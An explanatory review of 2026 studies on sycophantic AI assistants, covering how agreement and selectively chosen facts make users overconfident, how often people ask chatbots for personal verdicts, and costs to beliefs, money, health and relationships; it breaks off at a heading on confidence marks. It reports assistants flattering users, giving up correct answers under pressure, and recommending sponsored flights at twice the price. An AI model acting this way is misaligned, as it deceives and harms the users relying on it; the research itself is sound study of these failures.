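In the final experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, some versions of the agreeing chatbot supplied facts on the person's side of the issue, and others only validated the person. One-sided facts were the main reason people's views were more extreme and certain, while validation mainly explained their enjoyment.

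This result fits the explanation based on wording. Suppose the assistant gives the woman three true findings about how bad managers harm their staff, and none about how easily people misread criticism. Nothing in the reply would strike her as flattery, and she could confirm every finding without noticing the bias in which findings the assistant chose.

### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

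The results of Cheng and colleagues' experiment with labels don't fit the simplest form of the machine heuristic. Agreement changed people's view of the conflict about as much when they thought an AI had written the reply as when they thought a person had, even though they trusted the supposed human more, by about 0.6 points for ability and 1.1 points for integrity. The AI label also gave no advantage in Li and Aral's study.

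In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), participants read AI search results about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The results were slanted for or against it, and their tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant strongly affected participants' attitudes, and the tone had a smaller effect. Participants who held machine-heuristic beliefs, such as the belief that machines are more objective than people, were more easily swayed by the slant.

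People who already trusted AI were less easily swayed. Perhaps they used it more and had seen more of its mistakes, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It suggests that believing machines are impartial is different from trusting AI in general, so asking people whether they trust AI could miss those most at risk. The researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, so another trait of the people who held them, such as how closely they followed politics, could explain part of the difference.

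These results suggest that the machine heuristic is a contributing factor for some users. It isn't needed to explain why agreement persuades, because agreement persuaded people just as well when it supposedly came from a human.

### When praise gives the agreement away

If neutral wording helps to hide agreement, compliments should make it easier to notice. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested this with 224 people who discussed driverless cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either moved towards the person's opinion or stayed balanced. Separately, its tone was either complimentary or neutral. A complimentary chatbot that agreed might tell someone worried about safety that their concern was thoughtful and showed they were a responsible consumer.

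Moving towards the person's opinion made the chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust when its tone was neutral, but made it seem less authentic and lowered trust when it also gave compliments. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal without much thought, but start to see two together as a strategy.

Compliments didn't always do harm, since they also made people feel more as if they were dealing with someone, which tended to raise trust. People felt less pushed by a chatbot that changed its position to match theirs than by one that stayed balanced. The groups were small, with about 56 people each, and probably few participants cared as much about driverless cars as they would about a quarrel with a partner.

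Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a setting closer to such a quarrel. When the assistant's tone was neutral, taking the user's side raised trust in its integrity by 0.61 points. When the tone was warm, the gain was 0.57 points smaller, though this difference was barely statistically significant. The warm replies sounded like a close friend but didn't necessarily include compliments, so the two experiments test slightly different things.

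However, tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. A gushing reply may make the woman think less of the assistant but leave her just as sure that she was right to walk out. Removing the exclamation marks and praise would make an assistant more pleasant for people who dislike flattery, but its remaining agreement with them could be harder to spot.

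### More agreement doesn't always earn more trust

Naveed and Fain's experiment suggests that people don't simply trust whatever agrees with them, so an assistant can't always gain trust by agreeing more. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default had no added instructions. Of the other three, one was told to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, one to agree gently but with room to raise concerns, and one to agree even if that made its answers less accurate.

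In the main experiment, 200 people talked with one of the versions about proposals for a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and stronger moderation of social media. In a separate test, the researchers asked each version factual questions and had a simulated user keep pressing for a wrong answer.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Discussions after which the person was less confident |
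|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 3.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 9.7% |

People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default, with average ratings of 3.73 and 4.26 out of 5 respectively. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than every other version. But neither of the agreeable versions scored significantly higher than the default on any of these measures.

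The default may have left little room for improvement because it already sided with the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time on three standard tests, where a neutral model would do so about half the time. Heavier agreement may also have made some people suspicious, as compliments did in Sun and Wang's experiment. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a modest gain.

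The accuracy-first version's low score also has two possible causes. People may have trusted it less because it disagreed with them, or because it did so bluntly. Its instructions changed both how often it agreed and how it spoke, and people rated it well below the others for respect. If bluntness was the problem, a more tactful assistant could be accurate without losing trust.

The proposals had no correct answer, so people were not choosing a wrong answer over a right one. The accuracy scores came from other questions. People changed their rating of a proposal in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they talked to. The accuracy-first version seemed more likely to leave people less sure of themselves, but the overall comparison between versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

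In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two complaint emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. The final emails were about equally good in every group, so people's lower trust in the accuracy-first version made no measurable difference to their work in this experiment.

### How users catch it

Some users do notice when a chatbot flatters them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people detected flattery. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT.

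Stock praise was an obvious sign of flattery, and users complained of replies that opened by calling an ordinary question "beautiful" or "fantastic". Others tested the assistant with something they knew was bad. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Some users put the same question to Claude, Gemini or a search engine. Others noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answers on subjects such as medicine and car repairs when they rephrased the question.

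These users had all become suspicious enough to write about it, so the study can't show how many people never notice. But some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation wanted an assistant that affirmed them, and they said this helped.

Users who check an answer for praise would catch the flattery that Sun and Wang's participants distrusted, but they would miss the reply about the two years of pretended unemployment, which contains no praise. Asking another chatbot is a better check, but only a partial one. Cheng and colleagues found that all 11 models they tested tended to side with the user, so two chatbots that do so aren't giving independent opinions.

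Users can test an assistant for inconsistency whatever its tone. A few of the Reddit users posed as somebody else to see if the assistant's view would change, much as Naveed and Fain told each conflict from both sides. The woman could open a chat with memory switched off and ask, as her manager might, "An employee walked out while I was giving her feedback. Was I wrong?" If the assistant clears the manager as readily as it cleared her, its first reply depended more on who was asking than on what happened in the meeting.

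## How often do people ask for a verdict where no single answer is right?

A user who asks "Was I wrong?" is requesting a verdict, since they are asking the assistant to settle a personal question. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common such questions are. In a sample of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user, roughly 6% of people asked what they should do in their own lives. About three-quarters of these conversations concerned health, careers, relationships or money. Not all of them were verdict requests, because some questions, such as what dose of a medicine to take, can have a right answer.

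Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured verdict requests more directly in *LLMs as Oracles*. (Myra Cheng also led the *Science* experiments on agreement and conflict.) They call making such a request using the model as an oracle. They distinguish four things a person may want help with, and for each one the person can either hand over the judgement or ask for help in forming it.

| What the user wants help with | Verdict request | Alternative |
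|---|---|---|
| Understanding themselves or someone else | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging right and wrong | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | "What should my fitness goals be?" | "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
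| Expressing themselves | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

The last pair involves a verdict only in a loose sense. Cheng and colleagues include it because an assistant that writes a personal message from scratch also decides what to say. They exclude business letters, fiction, and messages in which the user only describes a situation or a feeling.

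### Checking the labels against people

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the messages into these eight roles or marked them as not applicable. To check its labels, two trained annotators independently labelled 219 messages. They agreed with the model on 72% and 74% of them, with Cohen's kappas of 0.67 and 0.71 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The annotators' kappa with each other was also 0.67, so the model did about as well as a third annotator would have.

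The model was much worse at recognising requests for an interpretation. Of the 30 messages it put in that category, one annotator agreed on 9 and the other on 14. Some of the others asked for a moral judgement, which is still a verdict request, so the annotators agreed more often with the simpler division into verdict requests and everything else. Each annotator agreed on 94 of the 120 messages the model labelled as verdict requests.

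### What the chat histories contain

Cheng and colleagues first labelled two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. ThoughtTrace, collected in 2026, contains 8,526 messages that 1,058 people sent to various models. In both, people asked for a verdict in over 90% of their questions about what something meant or whether it was acceptable, but in only about 45% of their questions about what to do. In the rest of their questions about what to do, they asked for options or approaches.

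The 90% figure may partly reflect how people ordinarily phrase questions. Many people would ask a friend "Was my manager unfair?" without expecting a verdict, and few would ask what factors might shape whether the criticism was fair. The labels are therefore based on wording, which is only a rough guide to how much authority people give the answer.

Verdict requests did not become more common overall during WildChat's 14 months, either among personal questions or among all the messages analysed. Within the personal questions, requests for interpretations and judgements became more common, while requests for options became less common. When the researchers left out writing and editing, the share of verdict requests among the remaining personal questions rose.

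Public collections may not reflect what people type in private, so Cheng and colleagues also asked Americans to donate data from their ChatGPT or Claude histories. An online tool labelled the messages, and participants shared only the labels and usage figures. The 52 donors had sent 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026, including 30,645 personal questions of the kinds in the table.

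Within each person's history, the odds that a personal question asked for a verdict rose by 40% a year (95% confidence interval 20% to 63%). A 40% rise in odds is a smaller rise in share, so if half of someone's personal questions asked for a verdict one year, about 58% would the next.

However, verdict requests did not take up a reliably larger share of a person's messages. One reason is that donors asked for fewer ready-made personal messages over time. Excluding the writing roles, the odds that a message was a verdict request rose by 30% a year. The number of verdict requests per person grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year, largely because donors' total use of the assistant roughly doubled each year.

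These donors weren't typical users. Of the 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified because they had had more than 50 conversations and regularly used an assistant for personal matters, and 52 of those completed the study. Selecting people who now use AI for personal matters tends to favour those whose personal use has grown, although this doesn't obviously explain why they also worded their questions differently. The models also changed over those years, and better answers may have encouraged more direct questions.

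Requests for interpretations rose fastest, with their odds growing by 76% a year. This category also had the least reliable labels. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini often assigned it because of a message's topic, so some of the rise could come from donors discussing their relationships more.

### What people think they ask for

Before seeing their results, donors picked the ways they had used AI and ranked them by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. When a verdict role was among a person's three most common uses, that person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the alternative roles.

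Donors ranked weighing up different perspectives second in the questionnaire, but it came second from last in their histories. The questionnaire's wording may explain part of this gap. It described weighing up perspectives as getting "more information to make a judgment", which could cover almost any factual search before a decision. The labelling model would have marked most such searches as not applicable.

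Nearly all the donors accepted the analysis of their histories as accurate, and about two-thirds expressed surprise. One wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Nineteen said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts, but nobody followed the donors to see whether they changed. The tool had described verdict requests to them as "Tell me what to think or do", a description few people would like to see applied to two-thirds of their questions. When asked about their overall use of AI, 25 said it was about right and 23 said it was more than they would like.

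### Do people ask a machine for more verdicts than a person?

In August 2026, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to ask for a raise or contact a lost friend. About half were told their partner was an AI, and the rest were told it was another participant. In fact, all of them were talking to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

People who believed they were talking to an AI asked for a verdict in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for those who believed they were talking to a person. But the researchers had told the model to play a human for the second group, so its behaviour also differed. To reduce this problem, they compared participants' second messages, sent after a single reply. The gap remained, at 16.9% against 7.9%, though even one reply can affect what someone asks next.

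Politeness might explain the gap, since asking a stranger to decide whether you should apologise to a friend puts that person on the spot, while nobody needs to worry about burdening a chatbot. Greater trust in the machine doesn't seem to explain it, because participants rated the two partners about equally trustworthy. Participants who had compared AI to something warm beforehand were more likely to make at least one verdict request, so the people who asked for verdicts didn't necessarily picture the cold, impartial machine that the machine heuristic would suggest.

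The assistant's behaviour also makes some difference. Cheng and colleagues labelled 95,405 messages from an earlier three-week trial in which 1,015 people were randomly assigned to a sycophantic assistant, one that challenged them or a balanced one. Verdict requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The difference is only about one message in a hundred, and flattery alone can't explain it, because the challenging assistant had the same effect. Both assistants gave more verdicts than the balanced one, which may have invited people to ask for more. The trend in verdict requests over the three weeks did not differ significantly between the groups.

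### Whom people trust on which subject

People say they trust chatbots more on factual subjects than on personal ones. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Between 63% and 71% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on public services, climate change, legal matters, health and elections, compared with 38% on personal relationships.

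Experts and online search ranked above chatbots on all six subjects, and friends and family did on all but climate change. Chatbots ranked above newspapers, television and social media on all six. People who used chatbots at least weekly were much more likely to trust them, but the survey can't show whether use builds trust or trust leads to use. The sample came from an online research panel, and 93% had used a chatbot, a higher share than other British surveys have found.

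People still ask chatbots about personal matters despite low trust in their advice on relationships. Among weekly users in the same survey, 31% used chatbots at least occasionally for personal or emotional support, which included help with important decisions. Of the 52 people who donated their histories, 81% said they asked AI about personal matters because it was available when they needed it, 65% because it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% said it felt less judgemental.

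Some users care more about a chatbot's apparent impartiality. For *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Around a dozen described chatbots as unbiased, neutral, logical or objective, or contrasted them with prejudiced people. One lesbian participant, who lived in a rural, religious area and was considering whether she was non-binary, said she would rather ask "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than someone there who might be prejudiced.

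Her preference is reasonable if the chatbot is fairer than the people she could otherwise ask, but that wouldn't make it neutral. Hobbs and colleagues argue that chatbots reproduce social biases while hiding the people and institutions the biases came from. Some participants also had doubts, though usually about flattery rather than prejudice, and one called chatbots "too pro-me".

Across 15 situations, such as preparing for a new sexual experience, LGBTQ+ participants were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot. That gap is uncertain because the comparison group had only 13 people. Transgender participants were the most sceptical, and only a third felt positive about chatbots overall.

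### Asking is not obeying

A person can ask for a verdict and then ignore it, argue with it or realise from their disappointment that they wanted the opposite. None of the chat histories shows what people did next. Anthropic says its own transcripts also can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

In the 520-person experiment, participants said which way they were leaning before and after the conversation. Those who asked for a verdict at least once shifted about 30% further than those who never asked. This is only weak evidence that the verdicts moved them, because people who were less sure to begin with may have been both more likely to ask and easier to move. Participants who believed their partner was an AI made far more verdict requests, but this belief made no difference to how far they shifted.

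People also don't always choose an adviser who will tell them what they want to hear. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. A questionnaire about each person's values determined which option those values favoured. Participants then read advice from three AI advisers:

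- one recommended the favoured option, for reasons based on the person's values
- one recommended the favoured option, but for other reasons
- one argued from the person's values to the opposite option.

Participants chose the third adviser most often, 40% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for each of the others. Many may have wanted an adviser who shared their values to argue against their first inclination. But the researchers inferred that inclination from the questionnaire, and a person who generally puts achievement first may still want to go to the party. For her, the "opposite" advice would have been what she wanted to hear.

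Participants were less willing to use any of the advisers when the advisers had more control. They turned down all three 12% of the time when they would only consult one, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act for them. The tasks were imagined, so the figures reflect what people say they would allow.

Records of real use show a similar pattern for work. Anthropic let a Stanford laboratory analyse roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. In nearly three-quarters of them, people set the direction, and they usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. People may treat personal verdicts differently, though, because it is easier to edit a report than to partly follow advice to leave a partner.

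### Replies that leave the decision to the user

When someone asks for a verdict, an assistant can respond without giving one. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, Cheng and colleagues suggest the assistant could give facts about PhD programmes, or offer support and encourage the person to reflect. The alternatives in their table can also be used as reply formats: several readings of a text message, the considerations on each side of a quarrel, a set of options, or edits to the user's own draft.

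The researchers tried two ways of getting models to reply without a verdict. The first was to add a note about the user's goal. Telling a model that the user wanted to work the matter out alone reduced verdicts, while telling it that the user wanted a fast answer increased them. When left to choose the goal themselves, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the fast answer 47% to 58% of the time. The second was to give four small open models further preference training, using pairs in which the reply without a verdict was marked as better. This reduced verdicts about as much as the notes did.

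The donors might welcome such replies. When asked how an assistant should handle personal questions, 24 of the 52 wanted an equal balance of direction and support for their own judgement, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and only 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

The results were less encouraging when another 198 people compared actual replies. Those asked which reply they preferred chose the one without a verdict 46% of the time. Those asked to imagine wanting to reason the matter out themselves chose it 53% of the time, which was not reliably more than half. Some people may have been reacting to the quality of the replies, since the retrained models also scored lower on an automatic measure of quality.

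Ordinary preference training can magnify even a slight 54:46 preference for verdicts. Under the idealised formula for that training, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that starts out equally likely to give either kind of reply would end up giving the verdict about 83% of the time.

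## What does misplaced trust cost users?

Someone who believes a wrong or one-sided answer may give up a correct belief, make a worse decision, lose money, harm their health or take less pleasure in other people. Researchers have measured some of these losses, while others are plausible but unmeasured. The apparent size of a loss also depends on the comparison, because an assistant can leave a person worse off than a more balanced assistant would, but better off than no assistant.

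### Correct beliefs

An assistant can mislead people without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this could happen even to a perfectly rational learner.

Suppose the woman with the job question suspects that most people who quit without a new job lined up end up happier. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that either 80% of them do or only 50%. She considers the two equally likely, and the truth is 50%. She tells the assistant what she suspects and asks for examples. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, tells her how to update after each one:

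new odds on 80% = old odds × P(example if 80% is true) / P(example if 50% is true)

A person who ended up happier multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A person who didn't multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

If the assistant picks ten real cases at random, she will typically get five happy people and five unhappy ones. The odds become 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵, about 0.11 to 1, and her belief in the 80% figure falls from 50% to about 10%. If the assistant instead picks cases that match her suspicion, she will typically get eight happy people and two unhappy ones. The odds become 1.6⁸ × 0.4², about 6.9 to 1, and her belief in the false 80% figure rises to about 87%. All ten people may be real and her arithmetic is correct, so her only mistake is to assume that the assistant picked the cases at random.

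Someone who had started by suggesting 50% would have received five of each and become surer of 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that if people state each hypothesis as often as they believe it, these shifts cancel out, leaving the average belief exactly what it was before the conversation. The group has learned nothing, although its members have typically become more certain.

The proof assumes users don't know about the slant. If the woman knew the assistant always chose cases to fit her view, she would expect eight happy people whatever the truth was, so she should stay at 50%.

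To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but it is easy to guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2".

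| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that obeyed the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Among people who used a fifth chatbot, which was told to praise their thinking, 11.8% found the rule. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Flattery may not be the reason, since a model could also treat a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. More people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group), which may make the random group's results look better than they were. The puzzle also took about five minutes, and people had nothing at stake.

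*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise in confidence on science and logic questions. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. On the last question, the students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Accuracy had little room to rise, because the model always argued against the student's answer and was right only about half the time.

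Participants had learned the correct answer after each conversation, and across the series of experiments this feedback made a large difference. With feedback, people adopted an assistant's answer 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to argue for falsehoods, so these rates are closer to a worst case. Still, on many questions people never get feedback. Someone who buys a bad laptop finds out within weeks, but someone who accepts a wrong explanation of a friend's silence may never find out.

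Feedback can also mislead people if the assistant has influenced which evidence they collect. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes an experiment in which an AI wrongly classed some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them.

### Good decisions

Greater confidence doesn't necessarily lead to worse choices. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared the choices people made with and without AI. Each of 1,510 US adults completed ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or chatted for up to four minutes with one of two assistants. One resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and the other was instructed to make them feel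 confident in their leaning.

The researchers measured how one-sided the assistants were by listing considerations for and against each choice and having another model mark which ones came up. Of the considerations that came up, 62% favoured the person's leaning with the ordinary assistant, compared with 77% with the more sycophantic one.

The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap between the choices of people who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 gap without AI. The more sycophantic assistant narrowed it by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Extra sycophancy therefore removed the moderating effect of the advice, but it didn't make choices more extreme than they would have been without AI. One-sided advice would have widened the gap if it had driven people further in the direction they already favoured, and 82% of the 249 researchers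 whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the ordinary assistant to widen it.

On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. But a narrower gap between people's answers isn't always an improvement. Two people might reasonably give a stranger different amounts, and they aren't better off just because a chatbot has made them give similar amounts.

These results seem to conflict with the rational analysis, but the ordinary assistant still devoted 38% of its considerations to the other side, whereas the confirming chatbot in the number puzzle offered nothing that contradicted the person's guess. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that users expect some slant and discount it, as the woman would if she knew how the assistant had picked her ten cases. This explanation fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their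 initial leaning, although they may differ from other people in other ways.

The tasks involved a few dollars at most, and few touched on anyone's identity. Conlon and Schwardmann name politics and personal conflicts as areas where sycophancy could do more harm. Experiments in those areas have found that agreeable chatbots make people overconfident and less willing to resolve a quarrel.

### Money

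In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people chose a promoted book when the assistant had instructions to persuade them, but it is less clear whether they lost anything by it. Afterwards, each person could swap the book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups, so people seemed to value the books they had been persuaded to choose about as much as others valued theirs.

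When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive assistant and by 1.2 points in the search group. Some people evidently felt differently about their book once they knew why the assistant had recommended it. Only 22.3% of those with the openly persuasive assistant reported noticing any bias. When the assistant had instructions to hide its intent, fewer people chose a promoted book (40.7%), but fewer also reported noticing any bias (14.6%).

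With an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% of people chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels showed which books were promoted but not how the assistant was arguing for them. Much of the assistant's influence seems to have come from describing the alternatives flatly or with caveats.

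Nobody in this experiment paid for a book, so it can't show how much money people would lose. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues with a clearer price difference. When the company running the assistant gently steered it towards a sponsored flight, most of 23 models recommended that flight, even though it cost about twice as much. The test involved no travellers, so it doesn't show what people would buy. A short request from the user can undo much of the steering. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

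OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and they reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. But placing an advertisement beside an answer is different from letting a sponsor influence the answer, and none of these studies measured what users of a commercial assistant lose to such influence.

### Health

People can come to serious harm when they trust AI advice that is wrong. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who was hospitalised with bromide poisoning (bromism) after following advice on cutting down on salt. Individual cases like this don't show how often such harm occurs.

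In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about five common health problems. Five of the replies were wrong, and the share of people who judged a wrong reply accurate ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for a headache with disturbed vision. In addition, 30% rejected one of the correct replies about a child with a high fever. Accuracy was still the strongest predictor of trust. The researchers judged the replies' accuracy themselves, without asking a clinician, and participants only said what they would do.

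An earlier experiment, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), found that people rated low-accuracy AI replies about as highly as doctors' replies and were willing to follow the AI's advice.

Frequent use doesn't necessarily make people better at judging AI answers. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed people a patient's discharge instructions beside an AI summary that was either correct or contained three deliberate errors. They tested 338 students in one experiment and 563 online workers in another. In both, people trusted the correct summaries more than the flawed ones, but the difference was smaller among those who described themselves as more dependent on AI. The researchers measured dependence without changing it, so they can't establish that it caused the poorer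 judgement.

People can do badly with medical chatbots for reasons other than too much trust. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what the problem might be and how urgently to seek care. Some used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The group without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups judged urgency about equally well.

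Some people left out important symptoms, and in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. But the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, so many users saw a correct suggestion and didn't use it. Correct suggestions were hard to pick out because only 34% of the conditions the chatbots named were correct. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Today's models are far more capable and may ask better questions.

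It is harder to say whether newer products put patients at risk. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF survey in which 41% of people who use AI for health information did so largely to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional. It also cites a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. The test used written cases rather than real patients, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to how researchers set up the tests.

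### Relationships

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. In the longest, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. They asked those with an assistant to discuss personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. They chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

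People with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference is small, and the sycophantic assistant's users didn't spend less time with others. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family. People without an assistant didn't complete the weekly surveys that asked about satisfaction, so the comparison can't show whether using either assistant was worse than using none.

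Ibrahim and colleagues think that an assistant that makes people feel understood with no effort may lead them to hold their friends to a higher standard. In a separate study of 592 people, those who had just discussed a problem with a sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make someone close to them understand it. They were also more likely to feel they had talked about it enough.

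Several other feared effects didn't appear. Compared with the neutral assistant, three weeks of sycophancy didn't make people feel less understood by others or become less humble about their own opinions. Another experiment, with 1,099 people, found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. Cheng and colleagues found larger effects when they compared an agreeing assistant with a condemning one.

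When 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic assistant, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were comparing it with an ordinary assistant that already took their side more than half the time, and they were discussing investments and tax bills instead of their own problems. A three-week study is too short to show whether years of such conversations would lead people to withdraw from their friends.

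### What people lose by rejecting right answers

People could avoid some of these losses by trusting assistants less, but they would also miss good advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. With the model, 85.3% of students correctly diagnosed one rare blood vessel disease, compared with none of those without it.

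In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | What the doctor did |
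|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | Switched to the right answer in 110, stayed wrong in 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | Kept the right answer in 31, gave it up in 17 |

Relative AI reliance was 0.64 and relative self-reliance was 0.65. These rates are almost equal, but the doctors had far more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They lost 61 correct answers by rejecting good advice and 17 by accepting bad advice. A doctor who copied the AI every time would have scored 87.5%, about five percentage points higher than the doctors who used their judgement.

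That doesn't make copying a good policy in a clinic. A doctor who copied every answer would have got all 48 cases in the second row wrong. The count also gives every mistake equal weight, because these were written questions with no patients. In practice, wrongly dismissing a melanoma is much worse than sending someone for an unnecessary biopsy. And if the assistant had been right less than 70.8% of the time on the same questions, the doctors would have done worse by copying every answer than by working alone.

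## Do confidence marks and source links help people judge an answer?

A display that only made the dermatology doctors more suspicious of the AI might have stopped them from accepting some of its bad advice, but they were already missing more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. To help, a display has to make people more likely to accept right answers relative to wrong ones.

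Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and users accept 90% of both the right and the wrong ones, or 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The developer then adds a warning, which cuts acceptance of both to 70%, so users accept 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. They now accept 4 fewer wrong answers but also 16 fewer right ones, because the warning has made them more cautious without making them better at telling right from wrong.

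A more useful display might lower acceptance of right answers to 85% and of wrong ones to 40%. Users would then accept 68 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which is 4 fewer right answers and 10 fewer wrong ones than before. The gap between the two acceptance rates, a simple measure of discrimination, would grow from zero to 45 percentage points. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) makes the same distinction for recommendations. It uses "sensitivity" for how well people tell good from bad and "bias" for their general tendency to say yes or no.

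The harm done by suspicion also depends on how accurate the assistant is. If only 50 of the 100 answers were right, the same warning would prevent 10 errors but lead people to reject 10 correct answers. Researchers often test displays with an assistant that is right half the time, which makes suspicion look less harmful than it would be with a more accurate one.

### What does "85% confident" mean?

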